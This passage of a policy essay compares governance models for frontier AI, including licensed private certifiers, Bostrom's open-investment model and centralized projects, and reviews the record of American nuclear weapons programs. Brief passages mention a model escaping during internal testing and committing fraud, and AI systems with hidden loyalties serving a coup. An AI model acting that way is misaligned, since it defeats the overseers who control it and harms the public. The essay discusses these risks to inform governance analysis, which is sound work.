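The evidence on motives and recruitment weakens the claim that careerists would inevitably run a state AI program. A government that offered good pay and chose carefully might attract capable people who also cared about safety. The same evidence counts equally against Schneier and Sanders's plan to cut researchers' pay toward civil service levels, since lower pay in a Mexican experiment attracted weaker applicants who were no more idealistic. That experiment is a limited guide, however, because it raised pay by only a third, and a state lab would probably have to match much larger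 private salaries.

Recruiting better people wouldn't answer several of the earlier arguments, because those arguments don't depend on bad motives. Congress would still be tempted to spend a second $10 billion to finish a training run after spending the first. A data center would still look cheap to a district that paid a tenth of its cost. Dedicated safety researchers would still know more about their project than the legislators who funded it, and they might ask for too much money because they believed in it.

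Green and Shapiro's criticism applies most strongly to precise forecasts, such as Niskanen's prediction that an agency will grow until the public gains nothing, or Tullock's formula for how much labs will spend to win a contract. It is safer to predict only the direction of an effect, for example that an exclusive contract will attract more lobbying than one that several labs share, or that officials will conceal more accidents where secrecy makes it easy. Researchers can check such predictions by comparing government programs.

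Wittman's argument weakens the claim that the public can't discipline a state AI program, because an opposition party could campaign against a public lab that overspent or a public model that was unsafe. But this argument and the one from democratic accountability both apply only to an open program, so they barely weaken the public choice case against a secret, centralized project.

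## The case for several private developers under public rules

People who distrust both a secret government AI project and unregulated AI companies usually want several private labs to keep competing under rules that a public body enforces. For many of them, the main reason is concentration of power. A single project would put the most capable systems under one chain of command, and nobody outside it would have comparable systems to check or resist it.

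This position still requires a regulator, and public choice theorists expect industries to capture regulators. Its most developed versions are therefore designed to divide the regulator's power as well as the developers'.

### Competing private certifiers

*Regulatory Markets* (Hadfield and Clark, 2023) proposed that governments license private firms to regulate AI companies. Gillian Hadfield is a legal scholar, and Jack Clark is a co-founder of Anthropic, which the scheme would regulate. A government would choose an outcome, such as a maximum accident rate for self-driving cars, and license several private regulators that could show their methods achieved it. Every company in the field would have to hire one of these regulators, but could choose which one and could switch.

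The private regulators would compete on cost and efficiency but not on safety, because their licenses would set the level of safety they had to deliver. Hadfield and Clark expect the prospect of profit to draw investors and engineers into building better testing tools, a kind of innovation they think governments are bad at.

One of their examples is the risk that someone will use a frontier model to make a biological weapon. The government would set a date by which every frontier developer had to hire a licensed red-teaming company to attack its models and look for ways around their safeguards. A group of experts would license only companies whose tests gave high confidence that a model wouldn't help terrorists make dangerous toxins. At first the experts would judge case by case what "high confidence" meant, and more exact measures could follow.

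Outcomes are much easier to measure for car safety than for catastrophic risk. Suppose the models that one regulator approves have a 1 percent chance each year of causing a disaster, and those that a stricter regulator approves have a 0.1 percent chance. Ten years without a disaster would happen about 90 percent of the time under the first regulator and 99 percent under the second, so a clean record would hardly distinguish them. The government would have to judge the regulators' methods, which requires the technical expertise it hoped they would supply. Hadfield and Clark accept that their proposal reduces the government's need for this expertise but doesn't remove it.

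Ball's proposal for competing private certifiers builds on theirs but makes certification voluntary. A legislature would create a commission to license the certifiers. A lab could ask one of them to check its security and safety against the certifier's published standards, with an audit every year. In return, the lab would get protection from lawsuits over harm that its customers cause by misusing its models. A certifier could withdraw this protection from a lab that broke the standards, and the commission could revoke the license of a certifier that ignored violations.

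The protection wouldn't cover a lab that had been reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent, or harm from the lab's own use of a model, such as fraud by a model that escaped during internal testing. Ball compares labs to telephone companies, which fraud victims can't sue just because a swindler used the phone. He also argues that juries award very different sums for similar harms, and that legal fees and other costs take up roughly half the money. But he grants that the law heavily regulates many of these protected industries, so his comparison supports protection only in exchange for real oversight.

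The protection could also weaken a lab's reasons to be careful. In the earlier example of two racing labs, an accident could cost a lab at most the $10 billion it was worth. If a customer's misuse caused the accident, a certified lab might lose nothing. Ball suggests a variant that avoids part of this problem by ending or reducing the protection above some threshold, such as $500 million of property damage. He thinks weaker protection might attract fewer labs, but it would keep the threat of lawsuits for the most damaging accidents.

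American states have begun to adopt parts of these ideas. Under the first version of a California bill, certification would have brought immunity from civil lawsuits, according to the state Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis, *SB 813* (2025). Fathom, where Ball was a fellow when he wrote his proposal, sponsored the bill. A later analysis by the California Assembly, also titled *SB 813*, lists support from AI safety groups and opposition from technology trade associations.

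The version that became law in September 2026 lets organizations apply for official status as certifiers but does not require developers to use one (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026, *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*). Connecticut is setting up a trial with up to five certifiers, and companies can use their approval as supporting evidence in civil cases. Illinois is closer to Hadfield and Clark's compulsory model because it requires large frontier developers to undergo independent audits every year from 2028. These laws are too new to show how certifiers will behave.

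### Shareholders and a host government

Power can also be divided between a company's owners and the government of its home country. In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (2025), the philosopher Nick Bostrom applies this idea to artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which he means AI capable enough to transform the economy and national security.

In his model, AGI companies sell shares to people and governments around the world, with a limit of perhaps 20 percent for any one country. Each company decides what to develop and whom to sell it to. The host government can forbid a product, insist on vetting staff, or halt work on more advanced models until the company meets safety standards. In return, the government promises not to nationalize the company, impose special taxes on it, or force out foreign shareholders.

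Because a government might break such promises, Bostrom suggests ways to make seizure less rewarding. The company could keep some data centers abroad. It could also build its machines to run only while enough foreign governments kept sending coded signals, so that two-thirds of those governments could shut the machines down together but none could do so alone.

Bostrom thinks this "dual veto" makes an extreme concentration of power less likely than a government project would. Suppose the company's leaders and the government's leaders each have a 10 percent chance of abusing AGI to seize power. If the two chances are independent and neither side can act alone, the risk falls to 1 percent. But if each side also wrongly blocks 10 percent of useful steps, 19 percent of them will fail.

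The two chances aren't independent if both sides want the same thing, and Bostrom's model partly depends on giving them a common interest. He wants political and business elites to own shares so that they will oppose seizure of the company, but a senator with a large holding would have the same reason to oppose an expensive safety rule. Bostrom also observes that American defense contractors have protected themselves by lobbying, hiring former officials and placing factories in important political districts, and AGI companies might copy them. These tactics, all familiar to public choice theorists, would weaken the government's veto.

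Bostrom also argues that his model would be fairer to the rest of the world than an American government project. He uses the Gini coefficient, which runs from 0 when everyone has the same amount to 1 when one person has everything. Americans are about 4.2 percent of the world's population, so if they shared a national project equally and everyone else had nothing, the coefficient would be about 0.96. He estimates that it is 0.90 to 0.92 for worldwide share ownership.

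This comparison works better for profits than for control. Bostrom allows some shares to carry 1,000 votes and others one. If 1 percent of the shares had 1,000 votes each and the rest had one, the holders of that 1 percent would cast 91 percent of the votes.

He leaves open whether there should be one AGI company or several. To help a single company win, governments might give it subsidies and tax breaks, restrict its rivals' access to chips and let it buy those rivals. These are almost the same favors that Stigler lists industries as seeking from government, so lobbyists would have a lot to compete for. With several companies, the government would have fewer favors to hand out, but each company would also have less freedom to hold back a harmful product, because a rival could sell it instead.

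Bostrom doubts that ordinary regulation could keep up if AI advanced very quickly. He suggests that an AI company could meet regularly with a government task force or have officials work inside it, and accepts that this could grow into soft nationalization. A government that started with only a veto might therefore end up directing the company.

### One Western project or several

*Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024, updated March 2025), which Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson wrote for the research organization Forethought, is the closest comparison of a centralized project with competing ones. It compares them on racing, concentration of power and protection against theft. Hadshar and Davidson call it a rough research note, and it contains arguments but no experiments or historical data.

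Merging the Western labs would end the race among them, though teams inside the merged project might still compete. Hadshar and Davidson think the gain from merging may be modest, because regulation could also slow the race. Competition can also improve safety when labs scrutinize one another's systems, publish safety research to look responsible, or sell safer products to customers who can tell the difference. Selling safer products probably helps least with the worst risks, because customers can't judge them.

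The effect of a merger on the race with China is harder to predict. A project with all the West's advanced chips might build a longer lead and so have more time to pause for safety work. But China might merge its own projects in response, and bureaucracy and the loss of competing ideas might slow the American one. A government that had justified the merger as a way to beat China would also find it politically difficult to pause.

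Their clearest finding is that one project would concentrate power, which they expect to happen in three ways:

- It would remove the rivals who have both the expertise and the incentive to expose wrongdoing.
- It would have less reason to sell its best systems, so everyone outside it would fall further behind.
- It would work more closely with the White House, since a president can pay more attention to one project than to five.

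A well-designed project could limit this by letting private companies adapt and sell its models, or by accepting legal restrictions on how it earned and spent money. Hadshar and Davidson object that these would be policies the project's leaders could reverse. A competing lab, by contrast, loses customers if it stops selling good products.

A single project would have fewer systems to guard against theft and more government help. But it would also be a more valuable target, so spies might attack it earlier and harder. A very large project could also have more employees and buildings to protect than several small ones. Hadshar and Davidson think a merger would do more to keep models from weaker thieves than from China, which has the skill and motive to keep trying. They also think the government could protect several labs at once, or require them to protect themselves, which would weaken Aschenbrenner's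 main argument for a takeover.

They conclude that a centralized project is "probably net bad" because it would concentrate power. But they call it "very unclear" whether centralizing would help or hurt, and say nobody should be confident it would help. They say they could be wrong if several labs prove impossible to secure, if regulation fails to slow the race, or if someone designs a single project with reliable limits on its power. They put the chance of disaster from AI that escapes human control below 10 percent, and someone who thought it much higher might accept more concentration of power to reduce it.

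The assumption that governments can regulate the race looks weaker now than when they wrote, because Congress has done little to restrain the labs. The verdict still holds, since a Congress that can't pass rules for private labs might not impose good rules on a government project either. Hadshar and Davidson similarly think the difference between good and bad versions of either arrangement matters more than the number of projects, and that both depend on a competent government.

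### Abuse by a state and abuse by a company

Competition protects against abuse of power only if no competitor gets too far ahead. In *Could a company overpower nations?* (2026), Ajeya Cotra, who writes about how quickly AI may advance, argues that one might. She points out that the leading labs have been within a few months of one another. If AI began to speed up its own development, that gap could become much larger. For example, if AI made research ten times faster, a three-month lead would equal two and a half years of progress at the old pace.

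The police and the armed forces might then depend on one company's AI for protection against that same AI. The company could make its systems loyal to its head, or keep its best models to itself and use them to develop weapons. Cotra considered trying to keep several companies equally advanced, but found this hard to arrange and dangerous, because a closer race leaves less time for safety work.

This is a serious problem for anyone who relies on competition, because the measures that keep labs evenly matched also keep them racing. Cotra suggests two other remedies, both checked by independent inspectors. A company would have to sell any model it used internally, and train its models to obey the law instead of the company. But the first rule would force a lab with a dangerous model to either sell it or stop using it, even for safety research.

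Hadshar and Davidson offer a milder version, in which the leader would have to sell rivals the weights of models trained with a tenth of the effective computing power used for its best one. This would limit how far rivals fall behind without letting them catch up completely. They also expect room for more than one lab as long as revenue is more than twice the cost of training. If a market brings in $100 billion and training costs each lab $40 billion, two labs could split the revenue and each make $10 billion. If training costs rose above $50 billion per lab, there would be room for only one.

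A state can also abuse powerful AI, and it already has an army, police and courts. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-Enabled Coups*, think the people most likely to attempt a coup are leaders of frontier AI projects, heads of state and military officials. They describe three dangers: AI workers loyal only to an institution's leader, AI systems with secret loyalties that are hard to detect, and exclusive access by a few people to AI capabilities such as designing weapons or planning cyberattacks.

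All three dangers could arise in a company or a government. A centralized project would make them worse because the head of state and the head of the AI project would be on the same side, and no independent experts would be looking for hidden loyalties. Davidson and colleagues recommend that governments buy AI for critical systems from several independent suppliers, which would be impossible if only one project existed. With several suppliers, a plot inside one company would still have to overcome a state supplied by the others, at least until that company was as far ahead as Cotra fears.

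In *AGI, Governments, and Free Societies* (2025), Justin Bullock, Samuel Hammond and Séb Krier build on the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson's idea that liberty survives in a narrow corridor where the state is strong enough to govern and society is strong enough to restrain it. They argue that AGI could make the state too strong by giving it automated surveillance and officials who never refuse an order, or too weak if private groups with AGI became too powerful to govern.

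On this view, a government project and an unregulated market are risky for opposite reasons, and regulated competition is a middle course between them. Regulators would have to adjust the rules constantly, because rules that suit five evenly matched labs wouldn't suit one lab that had pulled far ahead. If the leader's advantage grew too fast for regulators to respond, the case for direct government control would become much stronger.

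### Capture of the certifiers

Private certifiers could become as dependent on the labs as any public agency. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks chose and paid the agencies that rated the safety of their securities. Kalkar and colleagues write that a bank that couldn't get the top rating from one agency would try another. Securities backed by risky home loans received top ratings, and investors trusted them until the housing market fell. Hadfield and Clark add that the law shielded the agencies from liability for their mistakes and that no government body formally supervised them.

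Labs already choose and pay most of their outside evaluators, and the voluntary accord between leading labs and the Trump administration keeps that arrangement. Ball doesn't say who should pay his certifiers. The market would also be very small, and Hadfield and Clark warn that an industry of two or three companies can't support real competition among regulators. A certifier with two clients could lose half its income by failing one of them.

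The main safeguard in Ball's proposal is that if a certifier lost its license, all its clients would lose their legal protection. A careful lab would therefore have a reason to avoid a lax certifier, since a scandal at another client could lead to the certifier losing its license. Suppose strict testing would cost a lab $200 million a year, and losing the protection would expose it to $1 billion in claims. The lab would choose the strict certifier only if it thought the lax one had more than a 20 percent chance of losing its license that year.

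The commission might hesitate to revoke a certifier's license. Ball calls revocation a blunt instrument and reserves it for serious misconduct. If most labs used the same lax certifier, revocation would expose most of the American industry to lawsuits at once, including labs that had done nothing wrong. Labs might therefore feel safest sharing a certifier, which is the opposite of what Ball intends. The commission would have the same difficulty as Congress would in refusing to rescue a state lab it considered vital. The commission could make the threat more believable by limiting each certifier's market share, as Hadfield and Clark suggest, but with four or five labs there may be few certifiers to divide them among.

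He also suggests making certifiers' staff sell their shares in AI companies, keeping recent industry employees off certifiers' boards and capping the percentage of staff they can make up. These rules would reduce obvious conflicts of interest, though Kalkar and colleagues point out that qualified evaluators are few and often share friends, careers and opinions with the people they evaluate. Ball would also bar the commission from writing broad rules or judging applicants on anything except technical ability, which would help keep out the professional groups that he expects to lobby a central regulator heavily. But the president and Congress would appoint some of the commission's members, so an administration could still try to favor friendly certifiers.

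Kalkar and colleagues would require companies to pay into a common fund instead of paying their evaluators directly. The fund's independent administrator would choose and pay an evaluator for each company, and evaluators couldn't sell advice to the companies they checked. The fund has partial precedents in the fees that drug companies have paid since 1992 toward government review of their medicines, and in the requirement that public companies fund the board overseeing their auditors.

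This would stop labs from shopping for a lenient certifier, so it answers the rating-agency objection better than Ball's safeguards do. But labs could no longer choose their certifier, and Ball, like Hadfield and Clark, relies on that choice to keep certifiers cheap and inventive. The fund's administrator would also be a monopoly. It could reward evaluators for good work, but good work is hard to recognize when accidents are rare.

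In a centralized government project, the safety inspectors and developers would probably answer to the same officials, and no outside lab would have a commercial reason to expose a mistake. An interest group that captured a certification commission could do serious harm by getting unsafe models approved or a rival's certifier shut down, but a group that captured the only project would control the models themselves.

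## The record of nuclear weapons programs

Nuclear weapons are the longest-running case of a government owning and directing a technology that could destroy it. The American government has had to invent the bomb, manufacture it for decades and prevent accidental detonations. These tasks put officials under very different pressures, and the results have also varied widely.

### Inventing the bomb

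The Manhattan Project, the wartime program that built the first atomic bombs, was a military operation. Leslie Groves, an Army engineer, took charge in September 1942, and his scientists tested a bomb in New Mexico on July 16, 1945. The project cost about $2 billion through the end of 1945 and employed about 125,000 people at its peak. More than four-fifths of the money paid for the plants at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, and Hanford, Washington, which made the uranium and plutonium for the bombs. Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the bombs, received about 4 percent.

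Nobody knew at the start which method would work, so Groves paid for several at once. Engineers at Oak Ridge built three plants to separate the rare form of uranium that suits a bomb from the common one. One used magnets, another forced gas through porous barriers and the third used heat. No plant did well enough alone, so the engineers ended up running uranium through all three. Reactors at Hanford made plutonium as an alternative. Scientists at Los Alamos planned to fire one piece of plutonium into another, as in a gun, until they found in 1944 that the plutonium would start reacting too soon and blow itself apart. A small group there had been working on implosion, which uses explosives to squeeze a ball of plutonium. The laboratory reorganized around that design within weeks, and the Nagasaki bomb used it.

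If three independent methods each have an even chance of working in time, backing all three instead of one raises the chance of success from 50 to 87.5 percent. Paying for all three could look like waste in peacetime, but by 1945 the United States was spending about $230 million a day on the war, and the whole Manhattan Project cost about as much as nine days of that spending.

The Army owned the plants, but companies and universities ran nearly everything. DuPont, a chemical company, built and operated the Hanford reactors under a cost-plus contract that repaid its costs and added a fee of one dollar. Senators had accused DuPont of profiteering in the First World War, and its executives did not want to be in the bomb business after the Second. Its engineers insisted on giving the reactors about a third more fuel channels than the physicists thought necessary. When the first large reactor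 started in September 1944, it shut down within hours because the reaction was producing xenon, a gas that absorbs neutrons. Loading the extra channels with fuel solved the problem.

Several public choice predictions failed here. The main contractor wanted no profit and left in 1946, as it had said it would. Groves chose sites for their isolation, water and electricity, with little regard for which legislators would benefit. Officials were bold enough to build huge factories before they knew the methods would work, since delay was the failure people would notice in wartime. The goal was also clear, because a bomb either explodes or doesn't, and few of those involved expected a career in the organization after the war.

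Other public choice predictions held. A December 1942 report to President Roosevelt on the Manhattan Project itemized about $500 million of spending, a quarter of the eventual cost. Most members of Congress voted for the money without knowing its purpose, and the secretary of war persuaded Senator Harry Truman, who was investigating waste in war contracts, to leave Hanford alone. The project also continued after its original reason had gone. By the end of 1944, Allied investigators had learned that Germany was not close to building a bomb, but the physicist Joseph Rotblat was the only scientist known to have resigned for that reason.

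The Manhattan Project hid its work from Congress more effectively than from spies. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos, gave the implosion design to the Soviet Union, which copied it for its first test in 1949. This failure of military control, guarded towns and vetted staff weakens Aschenbrenner's claim that a government project could keep AI models safe from theft.

The Manhattan Project is famous partly because it succeeded, while wartime state programs in Germany and Japan failed. The political scientist Jacques Hymans compared later programs in *Achieving Nuclear Ambitions* (2012). All seven countries that began a serious effort before 1970 got the bomb, in about seven years on average. Only three of the ten that began later did, and they took about 17 years, although the science was better known by then. Hymans blames leaders who interfered in technical work and undermined their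 scientists' professional standards. Export controls and military attacks also held back some later programs, so management can't explain the entire difference. But his explanation fits the Manhattan Project, in which the president set the goal but mostly left the engineers alone.

### Manufacturing the bombs

The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), a civilian agency, took over the plants in 1947. It kept the wartime arrangement of government-owned sites run by contractors, and at first it could still build quickly. During the Korean War, DuPont agreed to build five reactors at Savannah River, South Carolina, again for one dollar, and all five were running by 1955.

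The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), part of the Energy Department, now does this work, and its large projects have gone much worse.

| Project | Early estimate | Later estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Uranium Processing Facility, Tennessee | $1.1 billion (2004) | $10.35 billion (2024) |
| Lithium Processing Facility, Tennessee | $0.9–1.5 billion | More than $6 billion (2025) |
| Plutonium pit plant, South Carolina | $6.9–11.1 billion (2021) | $23.5 billion, main building (2026) |
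| Mixed-oxide fuel plant, South Carolina | $4.8 billion (2007) | About $17 billion (2016), canceled in 2018 |

The Government Accountability Office (GAO) audits federal agencies for Congress. Its *Nuclear Security Enterprise* (2026) found that NNSA's major projects under construction were $4.8 billion over budget in 2025, up from $2.1 billion in 2023, and that their combined delays had grown from 9 years to 30. Ten of the 16 projects had missed their original budget or deadline. Three others had targets too new to judge, and NNSA was revising the targets for the last three.

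The uranium facility accounts for about 80 percent of that overrun. According to GAO's *Modernizing the Nuclear Security Enterprise* (2025), NNSA originally meant it to replace four old buildings. In June 2012, when the estimate was already $4.2 billion to $6.5 billion, NNSA dropped the laboratory, assembly and machining work from the plan. Two months later it found that the equipment for the remaining work wouldn't fit because the contractor had mismanaged its subcontractors' designs. Raising the roof would cost another $540 million. General inflation since 2004 explains only about $0.7 billion of the increase, and the facility will do much less than NNSA first planned.

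Overseers learned about the problems late. By July 2020 the project was clearly behind, but officials moved unfinished tasks to later dates in the schedule, so it appeared to be on time until May 2021. The contractor gave notice of large cost increases in July 2022, three months after the Energy Department had sent Congress its budget, and NNSA had to take about $200 million from other programs. NNSA's own review found that its project leaders had trusted their impressions, which were shaped by their relationship with the contractor, more than the project's cost data. Niskanen described this kind of information gap, though here the contractor knew more than the agency, and the agency knew more than Congress.

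Canceling the uranium facility would have been difficult. When a project's cost passes 125 percent of its original budget, the law requires NNSA to tell Congress whether it will stop or continue and, if it continues, to certify that no alternative exists. NNSA could hardly claim that the uranium facility had an alternative, because the building it replaces dates from 1945 and supplies both weapons parts and naval fuel. Keeping the old building open until 2035 will cost an estimated $463 million more. Budget constraints are very soft for any project that a country has allowed itself to depend on.

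Production of plutonium pits, the cores of nuclear weapons, has followed a similar course. NNSA wants to make at least 80 a year at two sites. It had called it industry best practice to complete most of a project's design before setting the budget, and it normally requires 90 percent. But GAO reports that NNSA let the South Carolina plant set its budget at 60 percent and start construction even earlier. Salem's *NNSA's Williams expresses disappointment in SRPPF* (2026) reports that the agency's head told senators in May 2026 that the plant's cost and schedule were "not acceptable" and that he was rebidding the site's contract. The $23.5 billion figure in the table comes from ExchangeMonitor's *NNSA sets $23.5 billion baseline for SRPPF main building* (2026). As of April, GAO was still waiting for an estimate of the full cost of pit production that met its standards.

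Some critics doubt that the country needs new pits so urgently. In *The US government's dangerous rush to produce new plutonium pits*, Spaulding and Asplund (2026) argue that NNSA is cutting corners on safety to fix a problem that leading scientists say doesn't exist. JASON, a scientific group that advises the government, estimated in 2006 that most pits would last at least a century, but in 2019 it urged NNSA to resume production while studying how they age. The Arms Control Association's *NNSA Holds Pit Production Hearings* notes that chambers of commerce near the two sites praised the economic benefits, while a senator from Louisiana, which has neither site, asked whether the country needed two plants.

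The South Carolina plant reuses the unfinished shell of the mixed-oxide fuel plant, which would have turned surplus weapons plutonium into fuel for power stations. In 2014, the Obama administration proposed suspending the project because of its cost. Congress, led by South Carolina's members, kept it going until the Trump administration canceled it in 2018, after the government had spent nearly $8 billion. At the same time, the administration announced the plan to make pits there. The project had brought thousands of jobs to the state, which fits Weingast, Shepsle and Johnsen's theory of local projects.

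NNSA wrote the contracts, so defenders of state control cannot easily put all the blame on the private contractors. GAO found that key subcontracts for the uranium facility neither rewarded on-time delivery nor penalized late delivery. NNSA also has few people to supervise the contractors. GAO's *National Nuclear Security Administration* reported in October 2026 that the agency's federal staff had fallen 11.9 percent from a peak of 1,991, while its contractors employ about 70,000 people. NNSA spends more than $20 billion a year through nine operating contracts. Giving each big project a separate contract item increases NNSA's control over fees and evaluations, and GAO recommends clearer rules on when to do this. The uranium facility overran even though it had a separate item.

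The weapons complex does better at work it has done before. At the same Tennessee site, workers finished components for a new version of the B61 bomb seven months early, according to NNSA (2026), and contractors completed the uranium facility's site preparation and power substation for less than estimated. NNSA set the bomb schedule itself, so finishing early may partly reflect a generous deadline. Private owners also struggle with first-of-a-kind nuclear construction. Two reactors that a regulated private utility and its partners built at Vogtle, Georgia, cost more than twice the original $14 billion estimate and opened about seven years late.

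### The bill for cleaning up

Early production was fast partly because the AEC put off dealing with its waste. Hanford's operators stored highly radioactive liquid in underground tanks, many of which have leaked. According to the EPA (2025), the Energy Department estimated the cost of finishing the cleanup at $107 billion in 2016 and at $323 billion to $677 billion in 2019. ExchangeMonitor reports that the latest estimate is $364 billion to $589.4 billion, with cleanup continuing until 2086. The department has spent $65 billion so far. Cary's *Up to $590 billion still needed to clean up Hanford Site* links the recent fall in the upper estimate to an agreement between the department and the state of Washington.

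These estimates are imprecise because they cover many decades and depend on how clean the site must be. Even after adjusting for inflation, though, the cleanup will cost many times the roughly $390 million spent on the wartime plant at Hanford. Officials in 1944 or 1955 did not have to answer for cleanup costs that would come due after they retired. A private owner might have behaved no better, since a company can go bankrupt and leave the public to pay. Nationwide, the estimated cost of the department's cleanup operations has risen by about $75 billion since 2022, according to the American Nuclear Society's *DOE nuclear cleanup costs, schedule delays continue to rise, GAO says* (2026).

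### How many warheads were enough?

The American stockpile grew from 299 warheads in 1950 to 18,638 in 1960 and peaked at 31,255 in 1967. This growth is the most striking evidence for Niskanen's model, which predicts that an agency will produce too much. The alternative explanation is that deterring the Soviet Union required that many warheads.

The armed services were encouraged to ask for more warheads because an extra one cost them almost nothing. The AEC's budget covered the warheads, while the services paid only for the aircraft, ships and missiles that carried them. Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, which supervised the AEC, was full of enthusiasts, and in 1951 its chairman called for a huge expansion of nuclear forces. The services also competed with each other. In the late 1950s the Army and the Air Force developed separate missiles, Jupiter and Thor, with nearly the same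 range, and the government deployed both. "The Origins of Overkill" (1983), by the historian David Alan Rosenberg, traces how the Air Force's target lists expanded as it acquired more weapons.

Deterrence requires more warheads than there are enemy cities to target. In the 1960s, Defense Secretary Robert McNamara's analysts estimated that about 400 one-megaton warheads would destroy most of Soviet industry. If half the American weapons survived a surprise attack, 80 percent of the survivors worked, and half of those got through Soviet defenses, the United States would have needed 400 / (0.5 × 0.8 × 0.5), or 2,000 warheads. It had more than 30,000, but thousands of these were short-range weapons for stopping a Soviet invasion of Western Europe, which President Eisenhower regarded as cheaper than matching the Soviet army in soldiers.

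Fear of Soviet numbers doesn't explain the early growth of the American stockpile, because the Soviet Union had only about 1,600 warheads in 1960. China, which had no ally protecting it, thought for decades that a few hundred were enough. But the Soviet arsenal later reached about 40,000, so American planners had reason to expect a buildup. The American stockpile also fell to about 24,000 by 1980, long before the Cold War ended, and to 3,748 by 2023. Agencies and military services with an interest in warheads could inflate the total but couldn't stop presidents from cutting it. The evidence supports the claim that agencies tend to oversupply when the user doesn't pay, but it counts against the stronger claim that they expand until the public gains nothing.

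### Near-accidents and the people who hid them

The United States has never had an accidental nuclear explosion. Scott Sagan, a political scientist at Stanford, set out to explain this record in *The Limits of Safety* (1993). One school of thought held that organizations can run dangerous systems reliably if they put safety first, train constantly and build in backups. Another, associated with the sociologist Charles Perrow, held that serious accidents are inevitable in systems whose parts interact in complicated ways and leave little time to correct mistakes. Sagan expected the history of nuclear weapons to support the first view, but after going through military records he concluded that it fit Perrow's better.

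During the Cuban missile crisis in October 1962, a guard at an air base in Duluth, Minnesota, shot at a figure climbing the fence, probably a bear, and set off a sabotage alarm. At a base in Wisconsin, faulty wiring turned the alarm into the signal for nuclear-armed fighters to take off. The pilots were already rolling when an officer drove onto the runway flashing his lights to stop them.

Safety measures created some of the dangers. The Air Force kept a bomber circling over its early-warning radar at Thule, Greenland, so that the crew could report whether an attack had destroyed the base. In January 1968 a bomber on this mission crashed on the ice a few miles away with four hydrogen bombs aboard. If the crash had caused a nuclear explosion, commanders could have mistaken it for the start of a Soviet attack.

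Sagan argued that the organizations learned little from such incidents because their members had reasons to hide them. Units wanted good inspection results, officers protected colleagues and superiors out of loyalty, and classification kept outsiders from checking. In 1961 a bomber broke up over North Carolina and dropped two hydrogen bombs. An engineer at Sandia, a weapons laboratory, later concluded in a memo that a single low-voltage switch had prevented a catastrophe. The public learned of the memo in 2013, after the journalist Eric Schlosser obtained it. Schlosser also described how another Sandia engineer, Robert Peurifoy, spent more than 15 years pressing the government to fit older weapons with modern safety devices. The military resisted because the work cost money and took weapons out of service.

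The theory of lopsided blame predicted both concealment and excessive caution. Nuclear weapons programs showed plenty of concealment but little excessive caution, because commanders answered for readiness every day but almost never for accidents. The absence of an accidental nuclear explosion is weak evidence of safety, just as a clean record would be for private certifiers of AI. Even if the chance of such an explosion had been 1 percent every year, there would have been about a 45 percent chance of going 80 years without one.

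### The agency that promoted and regulated

From 1954 the Atomic Energy Commission had a legal duty both to promote civilian nuclear power and to regulate its safety. In 1957 it published a study estimating that a severe reactor accident could cause up to $7 billion in damage. That year Congress limited the industry's liability to $560 million per accident, most of which the government would pay. When the commission revised the study in the mid-1960s, the estimate of possible deaths rose from 3,400 to 45,000. It withheld the new figures until 1973. By then its own engineers were publicly doubting the emergency cooling systems it had approved.

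Congress abolished the AEC in 1974 and gave its regulatory work to a separate body, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. The case supports the objection that a government with a stake in a technology regulates it poorly, and also shows that legislators can end such an arrangement. But it took them 20 years, and the change did not cover the weapons plants, which continued to supervise themselves. In 1989 federal agents raided the Rocky Flats plant in Colorado, which had made the country's pits, over environmental crimes. The plant never made another pit, which is one reason NNSA now has to rebuild the capacity to make them.

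### Naval Reactors

Naval Reactors, the office that runs the Navy's nuclear propulsion, also promotes and regulates its own technology, and it has an excellent safety record. By its own count, its ships have accumulated more than 7,000 reactor-years without a reactor accident since its first submarine, *Nautilus*, went to sea in 1955. The Navy lost two nuclear submarines in the 1960s but blamed neither loss on a reactor accident. Investigators thought that a burst pipe on one of them, *Thresher*, had probably led the reactor to shut down, leaving the crew without the power to surface.

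Admiral Hyman Rickover ran the naval reactor program for more than three decades, far longer than most officials stay in a job. He held posts in the Navy and the AEC at once, personally interviewed officers before letting them operate a reactor, and demanded direct reports of even small faults. Crews live beside the reactors, and an accident could close ports around the world to the Navy's ships, so both the operators and the organization had strong reasons to avoid one. After Rickover left in 1982, President Reagan set the director's term at eight years.

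Rickover was not a selfless official. He kept his post over the objections of other admirals by cultivating allies in Congress, and in 1985 the Navy censured him for accepting gifts from a shipbuilder. Naval Reactors also shares some of the problems of the rest of the complex. GAO has reported that the office's new facility for handling spent fuel is on its third revised budget and schedule. It also found that only the contractor had analyzed the causes of the overruns, without the independent review that Energy Department rules call for. Naval Reactors has been much better at preventing accidents than at controlling construction costs.

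State ownership alone can't explain the American Navy's record, because Soviet nuclear programs were also state-owned, and more secretive, and had far worse results. In 1957 a waste tank exploded at the Mayak plutonium plant in the Urals. Officials evacuated about 10,000 people without telling the public why, and the government didn't admit the accident until 1989. At Chernobyl in 1986, operators pressed the shutdown button on a reactor whose control rods could briefly speed up the reaction. Designers had known of this flaw since at least 1983 but hadn't properly warned the crew. Soviet submarines also had several reactor accidents, including one during refueling in 1985 that killed ten men.

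### No private arsenal to compare

No company has ever owned a nuclear arsenal, so the record can't settle whether a private owner would have done better at any of these tasks, though it can help distinguish good state programs from bad ones. Governments have developed the bomb quickly when leaders set a clear goal and left technical decisions to professionals, but even then costs soared and secrets leaked. Long-term production gives public choice theory its strongest support, although the American reliance on contractors makes it hard to say how much of the waste comes from public ownership. Safety has depended most on whether bad news reached someone with the knowledge, authority and time in office to act on it. Secrecy usually kept the news from reaching such a person, and Rickover's office was a rare exception.

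## The record of space programs

Space programs allow a comparison that nuclear weapons programs don't, because NASA has bought rockets and spacecraft in two ways since 2006. For some, it directed the design and repaid the builder's costs, and for others it set a task and paid an agreed price. Private companies built the hardware in both cases.

### Apollo

In May 1961, when NASA had about 15 minutes of experience with human spaceflight, President Kennedy asked Congress to commit to landing a man on the Moon before the decade ended. Apollo 11 landed on July 20, 1969. The program cost about $25 billion. NASA's administrator, James Webb, had told Congress to expect about $20 billion.

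Webb, a former federal budget director, had nearly doubled his engineers' estimate of $10 billion to $12 billion because he thought they had assumed everything would go right. This was the opposite of winning approval with a low figure and asking for more money later.

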